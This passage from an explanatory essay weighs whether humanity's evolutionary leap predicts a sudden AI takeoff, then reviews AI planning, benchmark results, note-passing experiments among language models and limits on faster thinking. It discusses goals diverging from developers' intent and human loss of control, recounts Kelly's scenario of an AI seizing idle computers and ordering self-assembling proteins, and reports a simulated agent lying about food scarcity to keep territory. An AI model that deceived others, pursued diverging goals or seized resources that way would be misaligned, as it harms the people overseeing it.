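Quintin Pope also accepts that humans leapt ahead. He thinks they did so because culture saved some of the learning that other animals lose when they die. He argues that AI developers have no such waste to recover, because they put most of their computing power into training a single large model, and the results last. They do not run billions of steps of learning, delete the result and then make one small change to the design.

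Pope concludes that the human leap has no bearing on AI. He compares evolution to a car maker whose cars sometimes explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other car makers face real dangers, such as fuel tank fires, but they can learn nothing about fuel tanks from the landmines.

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit disputes the biology. Animals already passed things on by means other than genes. Their young imitate them, some species teach, and beavers leave dams behind. In two areas of the monkey cortex, about a tenth of the neurons fire both when the monkey does something and when it sees another do the same, so monkeys seem well equipped to imitate. Kulveit finds it odd that animals did not pass on more knowledge if the gain was so obvious. He suspects that some other change made it worthwhile, perhaps culture beginning to evolve in its own right, and that nobody yet understands what the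 change was.

In his fairy-tale version, reciting a short phrase gives an ape magical powers. Apes might have had the ability to memorise and repeat the phrase for millions of years before one of them discovered it. The change would then be very abrupt, and it would not depend on how much apes could pass on.

The threshold model makes Kulveit's puzzle less serious, because it predicts that apes can imitate fairly well and still gain little from it. In the model, a group that passes on most of what it knows will still have few techniques if it forgets them faster than it builds new ones from them. But the model does not support Pope's certainty either. A group can cross the threshold by remembering better or by building more new techniques on old ones, and the record does not show which of these human ancestors did. Pope's argument requires that they remembered better, because remembering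 is the part AI developers already have.

Byrnes argues that progress in science or technology takes three abilities together: generating ideas and passing them on, selecting the good ones, and building further ideas on those. In his view, Pope explains only how humans pass ideas on so well. If you locked a group of mathematicians in a building for a month with pens and paper, they would come out knowing more mathematics, even though no new information had reached them. They would have made progress because they can tell a promising idea from a muddled one without anyone marking their work, and can then build on the good idea.

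An AI might pass on human knowledge very well and still be unable to do this, just as a good encyclopaedia cannot write its own next edition. Byrnes therefore expects a transition when AI gains all three abilities in every field. He agrees with Pope that evolution is only a loose analogy for training an AI, and he guesses that the transition will take perhaps a couple of years rather than happen in a single training run. That is sudden compared with the history of stone tools, but not compared with the days or months Vinge had wondered about.

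Pope does not rule out a fast takeoff either. He thinks AI systems could speed up AI research, or collect new data for themselves much faster than scientists do. He expects these processes to be less abrupt than the human leap, because neither would release a resource a billion times larger than the one in use. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, replies that these processes look much like what Pope says humans did. An AI that helps to train its successor is passing on what it has learned, and many copies of it could work at once. If Mowshowitz is right, machines could still use the mechanism Pope describes, even if the waste that made it so powerful the first time is gone.

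### Steps that happen only once

Vinge's last premise, that a faster way of testing will have the same kind of effect again, is open to a simpler objection. The philosopher Magnus Vinding argues that human ancestors went from having no cumulative culture to having some, a step that can happen only once. Machines may be better than people at accumulating knowledge, but they will be adding to a cumulative culture that already exists.

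Yudkowsky had taken this kind of objection seriously in 2013. In his version, much of the gap between a chimpanzee and the Moon landing exists because billions of humans can talk and write. The more of the gap this explains, the less is left for better brains to explain, and the less reason there is to expect a similar gap between humans and machines. He replied that humans may have only just crossed the threshold, and might be 1% of the way into the territory beyond it. People share knowledge through speech and print, which is slow and loses a great deal, while machines could copy a complete skill from one to another or make a thousand copies of their best scientist.

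But as he also noted, the first 1% of sharing could matter more than the other 99%. People who begin to share a little after sharing nothing can gain a technology that improves over the centuries. Perfect sharing might then only make that technology improve faster. AI Impacts sets aside jumps from zero for a similar reason.

History is some evidence against Vinding's view. In Hanson's figures, growth in the world economy sped up enormously with farming and again with industry. People had cumulative culture long before either change, so an improvement in something that already exists can still transform the rate of progress. Yudkowsky gives printing as another example, because its effects seem to have been larger than those of writing, which came earlier. Byrnes thinks that an observer amazed at what humans had done in the past 100,000 years would be even more amazed after another 100,000,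 although the step from no science to some has already happened.

A related objection is that AI, unlike early humans, does not start from nothing. Developers train it on books, scientific papers and computer code, so it learns in months what took people thousands of years to find out. A student can likewise learn four centuries of physics in four years, but does not go on to discover another century's worth every year. On this view, AI has improved quickly so far largely by catching up with human knowledge, and it will slow down once it has caught up.

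That is a sound reason not to assume the pace of catching up will continue. It does not make a later jump less likely, and may make one more likely. The first people with modern brains had only fire, stone and skins to work with. An AI that gained Byrnes's three abilities would have all of human knowledge to combine and extend from the start. Humans took a long time to become powerful because they lacked that knowledge, so their history is a poor guide to how long a machine would take.

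### Whether goals keep up with abilities

The second half of the sharp left turn, that an AI's alignment will not extend as far as its abilities, is also based on an interpretation of human evolution. Natural selection shaped people entirely by how many descendants their ancestors left, yet people do not generally want as many descendants as possible. They want food, sex and affection, which used to lead to descendants, and when they became clever enough they invented contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as a warning that goals can look right during training and later diverge from what the developers intended.

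They expect abilities to hold up better than goals because the world corrects false beliefs, even about things nobody has tried before. Someone with a mistaken theory of rockets, for example, will see her rocket fall over. Nothing in the world corrects an unwanted goal in this way, and an AI that has one can still be right about everything else.

Byrnes thinks AI developers are better compared to a designer than to evolution, because they do not work by breeding. He imagines a designer, Ev, who creates humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to leave many descendants. She gives them hunger, a liking for sweet things and a dislike of pain, checks that these drives produce the right behaviour in the Africa of the time, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, she finds ice cream, birth control and video games. The drives all still work as she designed them, but humans have replaced the world in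 which she tested them.

Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace think Ev should be fairly pleased, since humans have not died out and most still want children at some point. Byrnes replies that this depends on what you imagine Ev wanted, but that she would be surprised either way.

The story also makes the pessimists' case look stronger than it is in one respect, as Byrnes acknowledges. Ev left for 100,000 years, whereas developers can watch their systems, test them and step in. Optimists add that people have wishes even about things they can't do. Most people have no idea how to make a deadly virus but firmly oppose anyone making one, so an AI that learned human wishes could apply them to things no human can do. Byrnes is more pessimistic, because he doubts that people will keep checking every step once the AI is discovering things for itself. The human case is a real example of results diverging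 from goals, but nobody was watching, so it is weaker evidence about control than about ability.

### How much one case can prove

A single case can prove that something is possible. Humans show that a mostly blind process, starting from apes, can produce a species that other animals cannot keep up with.

One case can also suggest a mechanism, and the human example has been most useful for this. Pope drew from it the idea of lost learning, Byrnes the roles of selection and accumulation, and Christiano the difference between what a process selects for and what it happens to produce. Researchers can then look for each mechanism directly in AI. If they find it, their evidence comes from the AI systems rather than from the human example.

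It is much harder to get a probability from one case. Let J be the hypothesis that small improvements in intelligence, whether in brains or machines, tend to bring sudden and enormous gains in power. The human leap multiplies the odds on J by this ratio:

P(leap if J is true) / P(leap if J is false)

The numerator cannot exceed 1, so if there was a 30% chance of such a leap even with J false, for instance because of what evolution was selecting for, the odds of J can rise by a factor of 3.3 at most. Christiano makes this point about his own explanation, saying that the more plausible it was to begin with, the less anyone can learn about intelligence from the human case.

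Take someone who starts out giving J a probability of 20%.

| Chance of the human leap if J is false | Highest probability of J after considering it |
|---|---|
| 5% | 83% |
| 30% | 45% |
| Nearly 100% | 20% |

The bottom row is Pope's position. He thinks culture would have produced the leap whether or not J was true, so for him the leap is not evidence about J. Someone who thinks apes were very unlikely to become engineers unless intelligence is prone to jumps belongs in the top row. The participants agree on most of the facts about humans but disagree about how surprising they are, and more fossils are unlikely to settle that disagreement.

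Mowshowitz objects that the human leap must be some evidence for a sudden jump in AI. If civilisation had instead developed gradually over millions of years, everyone would have thought such a jump less likely. By the rules of probability, if the leap's absence would have lowered the odds, its presence must raise them. That is correct, but the rise may be tiny. Suppose someone initially gives a sudden jump in AI a 20% chance. She is 95% sure of seeing a human leap, and would lower her estimate to 5% without one. Seeing the leap then raises her estimate only to about 21%. Pope replied similarly that a world with no human leap would have overturned nearly everything he believes about learning, so he hardly considers it a real possibility.

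People also cannot tell how unlikely their own history was from the fact that it happened, because planets where intelligence never evolved have nobody on them to notice. Yudkowsky, drawing on work by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, compares evolution to lockpickers who each have five hours to open five locks, when every lock normally takes far longer. The few who succeed will have spent about the same average time on each lock, even if one was ten times as hard as another. But this selection effect applies to steps that took something like a billion years, such as the origin of complex cells. The few million years since *Australopithecus* are too short to hide a step that improbable, so the effect hardly weakens the argument from human ancestors.

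People who argue from precedent also have to choose one. Hanson uses the arrival of farming and industry, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil uses the steady improvement of computer chips. Another participant in these debates compared the singularity with earlier beliefs that a new world was coming, none of which came true. Yudkowsky complains that everyone finds a different comparison obvious and that there is no way to decide among them. He recommends working out causes instead. His advice applies equally to comparing machines with early humans.

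### Which of Vinge's conclusions survive

Vinge concluded that progress would be much faster, that the change might be sudden, that nobody could foresee its results and that humans would lose control. Even if an objection shows that the rise of humans is no reason to believe one of these conclusions, the conclusion may still be true.

| If this is right | This premise fails | Faster progress | Sudden change | Unforeseeable results | Loss of control |
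|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution was not selecting for what made humans powerful (Christiano) | Small changes to AI can have the same kind of effect | Survives | Loses its support | Weaker, because people would see the stages in between | Survives, with more warning |
| Humans leapt by saving learning that used to be lost (Pope) | Small changes to AI can have the same kind of effect | Survives, if AI speeds up research | Loses its support | Weaker | Loses its support |
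| The step to cumulative culture cannot happen twice (Vinding) | A faster way of testing will have the same kind of effect again | Survives, but perhaps without a new regime | Loses its support | Weaker | Survives on other grounds |
| AI starts with human knowledge | None, but the delay in the human case no longer applies | Survives | Could go either way | Survives | Survives |

Nothing in the table undermines the conclusion that progress will get faster. Christiano's slow takeoff would bring growth several times faster than any in history, and Pope accepts that AI research done by AI could move very quickly. To reject the conclusion, a critic has to deny either that machines will test options much faster than people or that faster testing will help them much. Neither of those claims depends on how humans evolved.

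The premise of suddenness is the weakest. Defenders of the threshold argument have to deny that developers who measure usefulness at every stage would see it rise gradually. Yudkowsky does deny this, and he may be right, but the support has to come from how AI systems work, because the human leap took tens of thousands of years even at its fastest, and the people living through it could not have noticed it.

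Loss of control depends partly on why chimpanzees never caught up, a question that has received less attention than the leap itself. Yudkowsky contrasts chimpanzees with nations. A poor country can grow faster than a rich one by importing what the rich one has discovered, so no country has left all the others permanently behind. Chimpanzees could not acquire the human improvements, because these were genetic and the two species did not interbreed. People facing a more intelligent machine would be somewhere in between. They could read its discoveries and use many of them, as they now use scientific work they will never understand, but they could not copy its methods of thinking into their own brains.

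## Whether AI systems simulate, learn and accumulate as humans do

In 2025 and 2026, AI systems became much better at solving unfamiliar problems, but they still retained little of what they learned while solving them.

### Planning with a model

Game-playing programs are the clearest case of machine simulation. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. For any position, its neural network gave a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win. A search procedure then used the rules to play out hundreds of continuations, focusing mostly on moves that kept looking good. After each batch of games, the program adjusted the network to predict the search's choices and the games' results more accurately, which improved later searches.

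The woman with the sofa went through much the same steps, but her model of the ceiling could be wrong. AlphaZero's model was the rules of chess, which are never wrong, so it could learn as much from a game against itself as from a real one. It played 44 million such games in nine hours on thousands of specialised chips, which is the kind of speed Vinge had in mind. A person playing one game an hour without sleeping would need about 5,000 years to play as many.

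Few problems outside games come with perfect rules. DeepMind's later program MuZero (2019) had to learn its own model of each game by playing. It predicted only what mattered for choosing a move, such as the reward and the likely final result, rather than the whole board or screen. MuZero matched AlphaZero at the board games and did very well at 57 Atari video games. But it could simulate moves quickly only after training on about 20 billion frames of each Atari game, which is more than ten years of play at normal speed.

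### Whether a capable agent must have a model

AlphaZero and MuZero plan because their designers built planning into them. Most current AI agents are language models, neural networks trained mainly to predict text, whose output can trigger actions such as clicking a button or running a program. Their designers don't give them an explicit model of the world, and some researchers have argued that an intelligent agent doesn't need one. The roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an agent can keep looking at the world and reacting to what it finds.

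Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that this cannot work for an agent that is good at a wide range of tasks with several steps. They considered an environment with a finite number of states, in which each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. An agent is competent, by their definition, if its chance of achieving any goal of up to n steps is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Anyone who can watch such an agent choose between goals can then work out each probability P to within:

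error ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Suppose an action works half the time and δ is 0.1. If the agent can handle goals of 11 steps, its choices reveal that probability to within about 0.24. The error is at most 0.075 with goals of 101 steps and 0.024 with goals of 1,001 steps.

A lever that sometimes delivers a pellet illustrates the method of proof. Suppose an agent will pull the lever 100 times and must first choose between two goals, getting at most k pellets or getting more than k. A competent agent will choose "more than k" when k is small and "at most k" when k is large. If it switches at about 70, the lever must work about 70% of the time. The agent could not have made these choices well unless its behaviour somehow contained that information.

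Agents that look only one step ahead are an exception. Such an agent may need to know which lever is best, for example, but not how often any lever works. In this it resembles the model-free learner, which keeps a score for each action.

Richens and colleagues also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a small average error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments that the agent can't fully see, although the probabilities can be recovered less precisely when the agent acts at random.

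The theorem shows that a competent agent has the information needed to predict what its actions will do, but not that it uses this information to plan. A driver on her usual route home may know what would happen if she turned left without ever imagining it. The theorem also assumes competence, so it can't show how competent any existing system is.

To find out whether AI systems simulate, researchers have to test their predictions. According to *WMLLM* (2026), language models can predict fairly well how an environment will respond to an action, especially when it consists of text. Most systems use such predictions only as an aid, however, and an agent can still act against them. WMLLM trains an agent to predict the result of each solution before trying it and penalises wrong predictions. In *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026), models predicted better when they could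 look up records of similar past episodes. Dennett's point about where a Popperian creature gets its information applies here too, since a system can foresee only what it has some basis for knowing.

The evidence is weaker for the physical world. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026) surveyed 160 benchmark tests and concluded that researchers "cannot yet tell" whether they do. Only 11 explicitly compared robots that predict with robots that react directly, and only four followed a prediction through to an action the robot carried out. Part of the trouble is that the term "world model" covers everything from video generators to predictors of what an action will do, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) explains. A video generator can produce a perfect-looking video of a robot lifting a cup but still wrongly predict whether the cup will slip.

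### Games without instructions

Vinge's argument depends on machines being able to handle situations they weren't trained for. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests this ability with small games that come without instructions. Players have to learn the controls, the dangers and even the goal by playing. People can solve all the games.

The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best AI score at release in March 2026 was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September using the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. With a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view, the same model scored 99.9% that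 day. The higher score reflects the change of harness rather than progress over time, and shows how much a model's performance can depend on how software handles its memory.

Someone who concluded in March that AI systems could not work out unfamiliar games would have been badly wrong by September, but it is less clear that the underlying ability jumped. A score capped at 100% tends to rise slowly, then steeply, then level off, even if the ability improves steadily. One way to allow for this is to divide the score by its distance from 100%.

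| 2026 | Best score, standard harness | Score divided by what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| March | 0.50% | 0.005 |
| July | 30.16% | 0.43 |
| September | 62.7% | 1.68 |

By this measure, the best score roughly tripled every month in both periods, though three results are too few to establish a trend. A plot of the raw percentages would show a very steep rise. As with the Royal Navy's warships, whether there is a discontinuity depends on the curve one expects. There is also almost no earlier trend to compare with, because the benchmark was new and the first scores were close to zero.

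Christiano's explanation of the human leap could apply to this rise too. Once the games were public, developers had a reason to improve the abilities the games reward, which they may have neglected before. But that would also support Ngo's worry, because developers would have overlooked an important ability and then caught up within months.

A separate experiment in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) shows more about what the models lack. It used 56 small text worlds with hidden rules and invented words, so a model could not rely on anything it had read. In one world, the player sees two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and must discover that two of the lamps show how to set the dials. The player can earn up to five marks in each "life", and every life starts from a different layout, so only the rules are worth remembering.

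| Average marks out of 5 | Told nothing | After several lives, remembering all of them | Told the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.21 | 4.57 | 4.99 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.41 | 3.07 | 4.68 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.25 | 2.13 | 4.62 |

All three models could use the rules when given them. They differed much more in how well they could discover the rules from experience, and the strongest model discovered most of them within a few lives. This is real learning from trial and error, but it lasts only as long as the model keeps the record of those lives.

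### What a system keeps after a task

A language model can store what it learns in up to three places. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. During a task it also has its context, the text it is currently processing, which includes its instructions and what it has done so far. It may also have a written memory, such as a file of notes that it can read later.

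Developers usually leave a model's weights unchanged while people use it, and the context disappears when the task ends. The model is like an office worker who arrives every morning with her education intact but no memory of the day before, apart from any notes she made. Pope's point that AI developers keep what evolution wasted therefore applies to training, but much less to what a system learns during use.

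Continual learning means updating a network's weights from new experience without damaging its earlier abilities. It is difficult because a network uses many of the same weights for different tasks. If it trains only on medical records, it may get worse at programming, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Developers can reduce this by mixing old examples with the new ones, or by freezing the original weights and training a small extra set. They can also collect records of what a system did and use them to train its successor. All of these methods work to some extent, but somebody still has to decide which experiences are worth learning from. People select experiences and learn from them continually, without a separate training period, and learning to swim usually doesn't make them forget how to cycle.

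### Passing knowledge to a newcomer

Even if each model forgets, a group of models might build up knowledge as a group of people does. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) argued that this would require models both to find new solutions and to explain them in a form that others could build on. Researchers have since run several experiments to try to create something like culture among language models.

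In *GLOSSOGEN* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents had to treat a sick alien. One agent could see the symptoms and act on the alien, while the other had the table of treatments. Each character they sent used up one second. They had 2,000 seconds in some of the 120 main runs and 150 in others, and in half of the runs they could also talk without limit between rounds.

Agents with plenty of time kept to English, but those that were short of time and could talk between rounds often invented codes. In one run, GPT 5.4 used "@L12gA" to mean a gentle 12-second tone near all six of the alien's faces, starting from the left. The codes often had reusable parts, so an agent could sometimes understand a combination it had never seen. Despite the codes, pairs with only 150 seconds still failed more often than they succeeded.

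After 14 rounds, the researchers replaced one agent with a newcomer that had seen up to ten rounds of the code in use but none of the discussions in which the pair had agreed on it. Newcomers did better the more rounds they had seen. Some newcomers asked what a symbol meant. One of GPT 5.4's codes worked in 97% of rounds with a newcomer, compared with 85% when the original pair continued. One of Opus 4.7's codes worked in 55% of rounds with a newcomer, compared with 94% for the original pair. Llama 3.3, a weaker model that never developed a code of its own, learned some of the codes Claude Sonnet 4.6 had invented but used them much less successfully.

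The stronger models invented the codes themselves, while the bumblebees and chimpanzees needed human-trained demonstrators for their puzzle boxes. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues conclude that language models already have the ingredients for cumulative culture. That is reasonable as a claim about ingredients, but the experiment shows transmission and not yet accumulation, because the newcomers only had to learn a code, not improve it.

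### A society that leaves notes

*TerraLingua* (2026) comes closer to testing accumulation. Twenty agents, all running the same language model, started on a grid where they had to find food. Each agent lived for at most 100 time steps and could have offspring, while a run could last 3,000 steps. Agents could leave notes for others to read, copy, change or destroy. The model's weights never changed, so any lasting culture had to be in the notes.

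Agents wrote notes that built on earlier notes, forming long chains. First greetings led to proposals to work together, then to rules for sharing energy and eventually to a master plan. In the main version of the world, the longest chain in a run averaged 175 links. In a comparison version, agents could write notes but not see them, and the chains stayed short. The notes were also simpler, scoring 0.60 on a combined measure of their language, compared with 0.68 in the main version.

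However, the notes don't seem to have helped the agents survive. Populations whose agents could not see one another's notes lasted about 2,250 steps on average, compared with about 1,670 for those whose agents could. The researchers suspect that the agents without notes lasted longer because they had less to think about. As in Rogers's model, access to information from others did not make the population better off. Some of the notes were also false. One agent warned that food was scarce in the south so that it could have the area to itself.

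The measure of complexity covered features such as vocabulary and sentence structure, but not whether a note was useful. Another language model judged which notes were new and which descended from which, and it gave most notes a novelty score of zero. A chain of 175 notes is a tradition of a kind, but a chain can grow that long without any improvement in the work.

### Improvement that lasts

In *The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (Zhuang, 2025), a group of four small models, each with between one and four billion weights, got measurably better. Each model solved problems separately, most of them mathematical. The other three then checked each solution, and the group kept it only if all three accepted it. The models chose clear solutions over muddled ones, stored the best in a shared memory, and trained on them after collecting about a thousand.

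On four standard benchmarks, the models' average scores rose by 8.8 to 18.9 percentage points. Most of that gain was possible without a group, since the best method for a model training alone came within 2.9 to 6.5 points of the same result. Larger models could already solve such problems, so the models also learned nothing that was new to the world.

Zhuang's most useful results come from removing one part of the process at a time.

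| What the models did | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing: the models as they started | 41.5% |
| The full process | 54.8% |
| No shared memory | 49.6% |
| No training on the stored solutions | 45.5% |
| No checking by other models | 37.8% |

Without checking, the models still generated solutions, stored them and learned from them, but they also learned from one another's mistakes and ended up worse than they began. Storing solutions faithfully was therefore not enough. The models also needed to tell good ideas from bad ones, as do Byrnes's mathematicians in the locked building.

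This method works well for mathematics because a model can often detect a mistake that it could not have avoided making. Checking a new recipe for manioc is much harder than checking a mathematical step.

### What a summary leaves out

Besides testing a single agent that remembered all its lives, Liu used the hidden-rule worlds to test how well knowledge passes through chains of eight agents. Each agent played one life and then wrote a note of at most 300 characters for the next. That was enough space in principle, because the designers had fitted the complete rules of every world into 300 characters.

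All six models in the study learned less in a chain. For most of them, the eighth agent did about as well as a single agent after four lives. Liu then varied what agents received and what the writers could read. These are the results for GPT-6.1 Sol in the ten worlds where it lost the most:

| What the next agent received | Average marks out of 5 |
|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and one life | 1.65 |
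| A note of the same length, whose writer could read the record of every life | 3.47 |
| The record of every life, with no note | 4.29 |
| Nothing, because one agent played every life | 4.24 |

A new agent with the complete record did as well as one that had lived through the events in it. Most of the loss came from writing summaries of summaries. A player can find some rules only by comparing several lives, but no writer could see more than one. Writers would leave out odd details that seemed unimportant, and nobody later in the chain could then compare those details with anything.

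The notes of GPT-6.1 Sol show how such a chain gets stuck. A fact that was right in one note was still right in the next 89% of the time, while a missing fact appeared in the next note only 14% of the time. If x is the share of facts that a note gets right, and wrong facts behave like missing ones, the next note's share is:

x′ = 0.89x + 0.14(1 − x)

This stops changing when x is 0.56. The real notes levelled off at about 50% after the fifth life. The culture model, where f is the fraction of techniques remembered, behaves the same way below its threshold.

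Human chains may do better. In a 2021 experiment that Liu used as a starting point, chains of eight people learned unfamiliar video games about as well as individuals with unlimited lives. But those players did not face a new layout each time, so the comparison is not exact. Liu's worlds are also small and artificial, and the code is not public, so other researchers can't easily repeat the work. Still, keeping the original records and writing each summary from them is a remedy simple enough to try elsewhere. Human societies could do this only once they had writing, and even with notebooks and archives, nobody has time to read everything.

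### Learning from machine output

Knowledge can also decay when it is passed on through training instead of notes. If each model in a series trains on text written by the one before it, the text tends to become less varied and eventually degenerates. Researchers call this model collapse.

Sampling partly explains why rare expressions disappear over generations of models. Suppose an expression appears on average once in 50,000 passages. A sample of 50,000 passages has about a 37% chance of missing it, and a model that learns only from that sample can't pass it on. Common expressions survive, so the text becomes a little more ordinary with each generation.

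Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, followed two models through ten generations of this kind. They measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. With no selection, the measure rose to 0.47 by the third generation as irregularities disappeared, but fell to 0.31 by the tenth. They prevented the fall by discarding the 30% of each generation's text that did worst on tests of whether a passage conveyed its content. Discarding a random 30% did not prevent it.

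This agrees with what happened when Zhuang removed the checking. Models that learn from one another's output can improve or deteriorate, depending largely on whether something reliable separates the good output from the bad. These experiments show that a large population of machines exchanging text at great speed would not automatically accumulate knowledge. Future models won't necessarily collapse, though, because developers also mix human writing with machine output.

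### Copying a trained model

A trained model is a file of numbers, so copying the file copies everything the model learned in training. No animal or person has ever been able to pass on skills this way. A person needs more than a decade to acquire a surgeon's skill, whereas each copy of a model is as skilled as the original as soon as it has a computer to run on.

In the culture model, this means remembering every technique, so f equals 1 and each new discovery adds to the total permanently. But this holds only while nobody changes the weights. To add a discovery, developers have to train the model further, which risks some forgetting, or store the discovery outside the model, which then has to find and understand it again. Two copies that have learned different things are also hard to combine, because training has changed the same weights differently in each.

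Copies share their weaknesses too, so a thousand copies of the best scientist would do a great deal of work but might all overlook the same thing. If three independent checkers each miss a certain kind of error 20% of the time, all three will miss it only 0.8% of the time, whereas three copies with the same blind spot could all miss it 20% of the time. Zhuang found that a mixed group of models improved faster and further than groups of similar ones.

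| Feature | Other animals | Humans | AI systems in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulating actions | Some mammals and birds, mostly over short distances or for familiar tools | Many steps ahead, including actions nobody has tried | Far beyond humans in games with known rules, less reliable elsewhere |
| Learning from real attempts | Common | Common, often from a few attempts | Good within a task, but usually without changing the weights |
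| Working out unfamiliar games | Limited | People can solve all of ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% on the standard harness, up from 0.50% about five months earlier |
| Keeping what an individual learns | Until death | Until death, with much of it passed on | Training lasts, but experience in use is mostly lost unless something records it |
| Learning from others | Common for simple habits | From early childhood, including steps that nobody understands | From human writing, and from other models' messages and notes |
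| Building on earlier knowledge | Seems to stop early | Has continued for hundreds of thousands of years | Demonstrated in short experiments, and only with good checking |
| Copying everything an individual has learned | Impossible | Impossible | Exact for weights and written records |

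## What faster thinking cannot speed up

AlphaZero could play 44 million games in nine hours because it never had to wait for anything outside its own computers. Solving most problems does involve such waiting. A simulation of a bridge or a living cell is only as accurate as its model, and people correct these models by observing real bridges and cells. Many human cells take about a day to divide, no matter how fast the observer thinks.

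### A dog's mind at high speed

Vinge doubted that a dog's mind run at high speed would reach a human insight, even after a thousand years of dog life. He called a mind like ours that only runs faster "weak superhumanity", and one that also thinks better "strong superhumanity".

Suppose a dog wants to get out of a garden and can think of trying the gate, squeezing through the hedge or digging. If it thought a million times faster, it would consider those three options sooner, but it still would not think of picking the lock. Faster thinking lets the dog predict and judge actions more quickly, but only actions it can conceive of.

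A human mind running at a million times normal speed would have a different problem, because one day in the outside world would feel like about 2,700 years and a one-hour chemical test like 114 years. Vinge thought such a mind would probably "burn out in a few weeks" of outside time. He also wrote that any mind whose capacity never grew would resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years, and at this speed a few thousand years would pass in a day or two of outside time.

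Vinge's comparison relies on machines simulating faster than people do, so his doubt about speed reveals a gap in it. Humans differ from dogs far more in what they can think of than in how fast they think. For the comparison to hold, machines would have to think better as well as faster.

### Kelly's objection

Even a much better thinker might have to wait for results. In *Thinkism*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly discusses a scenario in which a superhuman AI takes over the internet's idle computers within hours and, a few hours later, works out how artificial proteins fold. It emails orders to several laboratories and two days later receives proteins that assemble themselves into a device for building still better technology. Kelly himself predicts that "not much" will happen the day after such an AI appears.

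Kevin Kelly uses "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. In his view, nobody could find out how cells age just by reading every scientific paper and thinking hard, because the papers do not contain enough of the right data. Experiments on living things take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider to learn anything new about particles. A computer can run a simulated cell at high speed, but somebody has to test the simulation against real cells, which live at their usual pace.

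Kelly accepts that AI will speed up science, so his argument is much stronger against Vinge's "day or two" than against rapid progress over several years. There are also two good replies to it.

Existing data may contain more than people have managed to get out of them. In 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many natural proteins about as accurately as laboratories could measure them, a problem biologists had worked on for half a century. It needed no new experiments to do this, but it had learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out since the 1970s, so its quick predictions depended on decades of slow laboratory work.

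The second reply is that a better thinker learns more from each experiment. Suppose one of 1,000 samples contains a contaminant, and a test for it takes a week. Testing the samples one at a time will take about 500 weeks on average. But testing a mixture of drops from half the samples shows which half contains the contaminant, and repeatedly halving the remaining group in this way will find it in ten weeks.

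A cleverer design needs only one week. The tester numbers the samples in binary, which takes ten digits, and prepares ten mixtures, one for each digit. Each mixture contains a drop of every sample that has a 1 in that position. After a week, the ten results give the contaminated sample's number in binary. Each test still takes a week, but good thinking has cut the search from nearly ten years to one week. A dog that merely thought faster would still test one sample at a time. Even good thinking can't shorten the search further unless someone invents a quicker test.

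### What waiting does to a speed-up

A simple formula shows how much a project gains from faster thinking. Let w be the share of the project's time that goes on physical waiting, and suppose the rest is thinking, which becomes k times faster. Then:

speed-up = 1 / [w + (1 − w)/k]

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a project needs one year of waiting and nine years of thinking, w is 10%. If thinking becomes 1,000 times faster, the nine years shrink to just over three days but the year of waiting remains, so the whole project goes 9.9 times faster.

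| Share of time spent waiting | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 500 | 1,000 |

To go 1,000 times faster, even with instant thinking, a ten-year project could include less than four days of waiting.

Better judgement reduces the time spent waiting for experiments. If the researchers in the ten-year project can do without half of their experiments, they wait six months instead of a year, and the speed-up rises from 9.9 to almost 20. If they instead made their thinking another 1,000 times faster, the speed-up would rise by less than 1%. Once thinking is fast, nearly all further gains come from choosing experiments well, running several at once or finding quicker ones.

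The formula can also overestimate how much time faster thinking saves. It treats thinking and waiting as separate periods, but most researchers think while they wait, and speeding up that thinking saves no time. Fast thinkers may also produce so many plausible ideas that they need more experiments to sort through them.

### Where a computer can do the checking

The share of time spent waiting varies enormously between fields. In formally verified mathematics, a program checks every step of a proof written in a computer-readable language. The check often takes seconds or minutes, and nothing outside the computer has to happen. But it does not show whether the theorem is worth proving or whether its formal wording matches what mathematicians meant by it.

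Much of software is similar, because a computer can run a program and test the result. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a test in which the company gives each new model some code for training a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic produced these figures itself and warns that the speed-up depends on how inefficient the original code was. People set the goal and the tests in advance, which is often the hard part of writing software.

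Work that passes a test may still need human review. Anthropic says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that human review of this code became a bottleneck. The company now also uses Claude to review code. In a trial on past changes, Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of the company's website, so people still have a lot to check.

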